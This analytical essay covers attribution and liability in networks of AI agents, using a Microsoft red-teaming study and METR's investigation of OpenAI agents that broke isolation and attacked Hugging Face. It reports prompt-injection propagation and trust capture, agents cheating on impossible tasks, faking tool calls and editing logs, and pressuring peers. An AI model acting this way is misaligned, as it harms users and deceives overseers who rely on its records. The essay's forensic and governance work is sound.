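Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted on forums, exchanged private messages and traded goods. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so agents could act without anyone prompting them. The researchers identified four risks that arise only when agents interact:

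| Risk | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Sent one agent a request to disclose private data and pass the request on | All six agents in the test group complied |
| Amplification | Manipulated one agent into falsely accusing another, and nudged a few more to support it | 299 comments from 42 agents |
| Trust capture | Had three agents under their control vouch for one another | "Many" agents disclosed information |
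| Invisibility | Gave one agent a pretext for questioning another | The second agent disclosed medical and other private details |

The researchers wrote the first message, so they knew where each chain began. Without that message, six agents would almost certainly not have disclosed their users' data one after another. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. This used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' users had to pay for.

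The rate of spread is much less certain. If each agent had a 60% chance of passing the message on, it would still get through six agents about 5% of the time (0.6⁶). The 299 comments are also hard to interpret. The agent that made the accusation wrote 108 of them, so the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each, and the researchers had nudged some of those agents to take part. The researchers would have needed a similar accusation without nudges to measure the effect of nudging.

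The last test is the most worrying for attribution. The intermediary wrote its own, friendlier questions instead of forwarding the attacker's words, so the target's records contained no trace of the attacker. An investigator with only those records would name the intermediary as the source. To trace the influence past the intermediary, the investigator would need records of both conversations.

Some agents also became more resistant to attacks. One wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and others later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before. The shared wording is reasonable evidence that the post influenced them, although agents on related models may phrase refusals similarly. It also means that the early attacks changed the network before the researchers ran the later ones, so the results of successive tests aren't independent.

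### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate through a server they used to install software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

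The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, so they could check one record against the other. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of six more. With an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, METR had traced only three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors. OpenAI later traced six.

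The larger set of logs changed METR's conclusions because the investigators learned only then that agents had faked some of their tool calls. Anyone who receives selected logs should run a test like this before relying on them.

The figure of 700 is inferred from classifications by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used because the transcripts were far too long for people to read. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misrepresented some of what it read. METR noticed no specific lies but did find ordinary errors, including an early chart that left out a large amount of data. "About 700" could still be a reasonable estimate if quite a few classifications were wrong, but those errors would make a list of individual culprits unreliable.

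METR doesn't know why a large group of agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12. The investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training.

### Did messages draw the agents in?

The attackers could have behaved alike without influencing one another, because about 95% of them ran on one experimental OpenAI model and all or nearly all had tasks from the same benchmark. Many of these tasks were impossible, so the agents also had a problem in common. According to Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's own report, the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. Those 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the discussion on the board, about 47 times as much per task as the others.

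The tendency to communicate seems to come mainly from the model and the tasks. Shivam writes in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had been leaving one another notes since training runs in May. In early July, OpenAI replaced the server they were using, which erased the messages. New agents began work on the evening of July 7, and by the following afternoon some were communicating again. About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about these exchanges set up what became the main board. Replacing the server was in effect an intervention that removed the old messages but left the tasks in place, and the behaviour returned within a day. However, the model may have learned the habit from earlier boards during training.

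These common causes explain the attack itself much less well. On the morning of July 11, the share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another reproduced the method and posted it. The model and the tasks didn't change that morning, so they can't explain the sudden rise by themselves.

The reasons agents gave are ambiguous evidence of peer influence. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the benchmark's automatic scorer, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Many agents had more than one reason. Peers could also have influenced agents that wanted information about the scorer, since an agent could want it because of its task but learn from the board that Hugging Face might have the answer.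 The agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue also mentioned that its task was impossible. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

Investigators can sometimes use the transcripts to distinguish copying from coincidence. On July 9, one agent created a directory to serve as its mailbox. About five hours later, another agent did the same, treating the idea as new in its reasoning. A later agent inspected an existing mailbox and explicitly followed the "new convention". The transcripts suggest that at least two agents had the idea independently before others copied it, though someone who saw only the board could easily conclude that the idea had spread from the first mailbox.

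The model and the impossible tasks probably led agents to look for ways to cheat, and messages probably led so many of them to attack Hugging Face rather than try something else. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes a security manager who says that the impossible tasks essentially triggered the incident. Messages could still have had a large effect, since the tasks may have led agents to the board, and the board may have led them to the attack. In mediation analysis, this would mean that part of the tasks' effect passed through the board.

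Nobody can say how much the board contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and METR analysed only those that had used the board. It would help to know how many agents with the same model and equally hopeless tasks attacked Hugging Face without seeing the board. Even this comparison would probably exaggerate the board's effect, because agents often found the board while already looking for ways to cheat.

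It would be more convincing to run replays in a simulated copy of the network, with and without the post about the attack. If the true effect were close to a rise from 20% to 90%, about ten runs in each group would probably be enough to detect it. But OpenAI deactivated the main model after the incident, and METR couldn't query it. Replays with GPT-5.6 Sol would be easier to arrange, but might not reveal much about the main model.

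A replay could also remove one agent instead of one post. About 700 agents took part, so removing just one would probably have changed little in most cases, and the synergy residual could therefore be close to 1. The agent that discovered how to read the files may be an exception, unless another agent would soon have discovered this too.

### Agents that gave up their own tasks

The board also gave agents a way to harm one another. Coordinating agents recruited others for experiments that risked ruining the recruits' own tasks. In one case, an agent urged another to run an experiment that could permanently crash the second agent. The second agent agreed, announced the test and never reported back. Its transcript ends right after the experiment. The request and the agreement are on record, but the claim that the experiment caused the crash is a strong inference.

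The evidence is weaker in another case, where seven agents stopped running within five minutes and another agent then warned the board against a particular experiment. No more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. METR thinks the seven had probably disabled themselves by running the experiment, but didn't confirm this.

Recruiters told reluctant agents that they had nothing to lose. These agents had already seen the answer to their task by illegitimate means, and agents on the board wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the reluctant agents could have passed by submitting the answer. One agent appears to have pressed another to keep its promise to submit a deliberately wrong answer instead. The second agent was reluctant but finally reasoned that it would do so, although METR isn't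 sure that it submitted the wrong answer.

If one agent persuaded another not to submit an answer it had already obtained by cheating, the second agent lost a pass compared with submitting that answer, but nothing compared with an honest attempt at an impossible task. OpenAI lost nothing useful either, since a pass obtained by cheating would only have made the test results less accurate. Investigators can establish from the record that one agent talked another out of a passing score, but whether this counts as harm depends on which baseline they compare the outcome with.

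### Records that attribution needs

Better records would have answered several of these questions, or answered them sooner. The table lists what an investigator would want, with examples from the stock network:

| Record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, with their senders and readers | C opened B's latest summary | An intermediary at Microsoft rewrote a request, so a search for the attacker's words would have failed |
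| Tool calls, as sent and as carried out | C's order, as logged by both C and the warehouse | METR found at least 96 transcripts with faked tool calls |
| Memory and instructions, with every change | The figure that B saved on Monday | An agent at Microsoft added an attacker's text to its own standing instructions |
| Delegation, back to the first request | Who asked B for a summary | In a sample of 30 OpenAI agents, nine had assignments that led back to one coordinator |
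| An identity that no other agent can use | A's signature on its figure | An OpenAI agent accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action |
| The owner | The company that runs A | Three apparently independent agents at Microsoft belonged to one attacker |

Agents must not be able to alter these logs. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit their own memory and operating instructions. OpenAI's agents edited whatever logs they could reach, though not the ones METR used. They also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. Those that METR found were small, obvious tests, but more careful fakes would have been harder to spot. The best protection is a second record kept by the system that receives the command, because an agent would then have to tamper with both.

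An agent's account of its work can be misleading, as can the name it uses. One agent on Microsoft's platform claimed to have completed a verification, but the system's logs did not support that claim.

Records of what agents read are as important as records of what they write. In the Chirper audit, researchers had to guess what agents had read based on the posts they commented on, whereas METR could often find the point where an agent read a message and then changed its plans. Agents can't always remember this history themselves. After a reset wiped part of its memory, one OpenAI agent found messages on the board that it had written but didn't remember sending.

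Such detailed logs are expensive to analyse. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in OpenAI API credits. The logs would also gather private information in one place, such as the medical details in Microsoft's test. One compromise would be to keep a permanent record of who sent what to whom, and store the full text encrypted for use only after serious incidents.

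METR favours a similar division of effort for investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Investigators would use the deeper examinations to determine what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them, which they can't do from a log of events alone.

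### Tracing an agent to its owner

Even a complete log of an agent's actions may not identify the person or company that runs it. According to Xakep, OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only several days after the attack ended. A victim that sees only an unfamiliar account has much less evidence than OpenAI, which could search its own systems.

After the accidental impersonation, some of OpenAI's agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, which partly solved the problem of identity. By the end of July 13, nineteen agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of all messages on the board. Signatures can show that two messages came from the same key, but not who runs the agent that holds it. They also protect only those who check them, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

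A signature can lead to an owner only if someone other than the agent issues the key and records who is responsible for it. Such records would help agents as well as investigators. In Microsoft's trust-capture test, three agents with official-sounding names contacted a victim about the same invented audit, and each referred the victim to the other two for confirmation. If the victim could have seen that all three had the same owner, it would have had good reason to count them as one source.

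Who can require such a system depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of deployment. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can impose any identity and logging rules it chooses. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. Open environments have no central authority, so an investigator may be unable to trace an incident beyond an unregistered agent. The controls that Reid and colleagues recommend depend on closing several gaps, one of which is agent identity standards.

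The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit neatly into one tier, because OpenAI ran the agents but they routed part of the attack through a computing environment that another company's customer had rented. A full account therefore needed records from organisations that had never agreed to share them. Governments have begun to work on the problem. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced an initiative on AI agents that prioritises identity, authorisation and security.

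### Who is answerable

An agent can't pay damages, so liability has to fall on people or organisations. Shapira and colleagues therefore use "responsibility" to mean human and institutional accountability. They distinguish an agent's owner, who configures it and controls its permissions, from the provider of its model and from non-owners who only talk to it. All three can contribute to the same harm.

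The attack on Hugging Face is simpler than most cases in one respect, because OpenAI ran all 700 agents known to have taken part. Investigators can tell whose agents did the damage without working out which ones did it. If the agents had belonged to 700 companies, each company could have argued that the attack would have happened without its agent, and most would probably have been right.

Courts have dealt with a related problem on a small scale. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the direction of a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit him. The Supreme Court of California held each hunter liable unless he could show that he hadn't caused the injury. That seems fair for two careless hunters, but it would be harsh on the owners of hundreds of agents, some of which may only have read a message or passed one on.

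Causing harm is also different from being answerable for it. The attack used credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included impossible tasks. Both probably contributed to what happened, but neither makes those people answerable for a break-in. Conversely, an owner may have been careless even if investigators never establish which message caused its agent to misbehave. Shapira and colleagues deliberately ignored the security recommendations for their agents' software, which warn against letting untrusted people communicate with the agents. A business that did the same could find this hard to defend, whatever the exact sequence of events.

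Liability is hardest to settle when a harmful request passes through agents with different owners. In Microsoft's invisibility test, the attacker's owner would be the obvious person to hold liable, but only the intermediary appeared in the victim's records. The intermediary's owner didn't know about the request and was arguably a victim too. The target's owner had trusted an agent that disclosed private data when another agent asked for it. The platform had let the agents contact one another, and the model's provider had trained a model that complied. Any of them might have prevented the disclosure, but each could argue that someone else was better placed to do so.

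The evidence would be spread among the agents' owners, and each would have reasons to withhold whatever made its own agent look bad. Identity standards would help establish whose agents were involved, but not who should pay for the losses. Organisations that share an environment can agree in advance to preserve their logs, give an independent investigator access to them, and divide losses by a stated rule. But in an open environment, the victim may have no agreement with the attacker's owner and no way to find out who that is.
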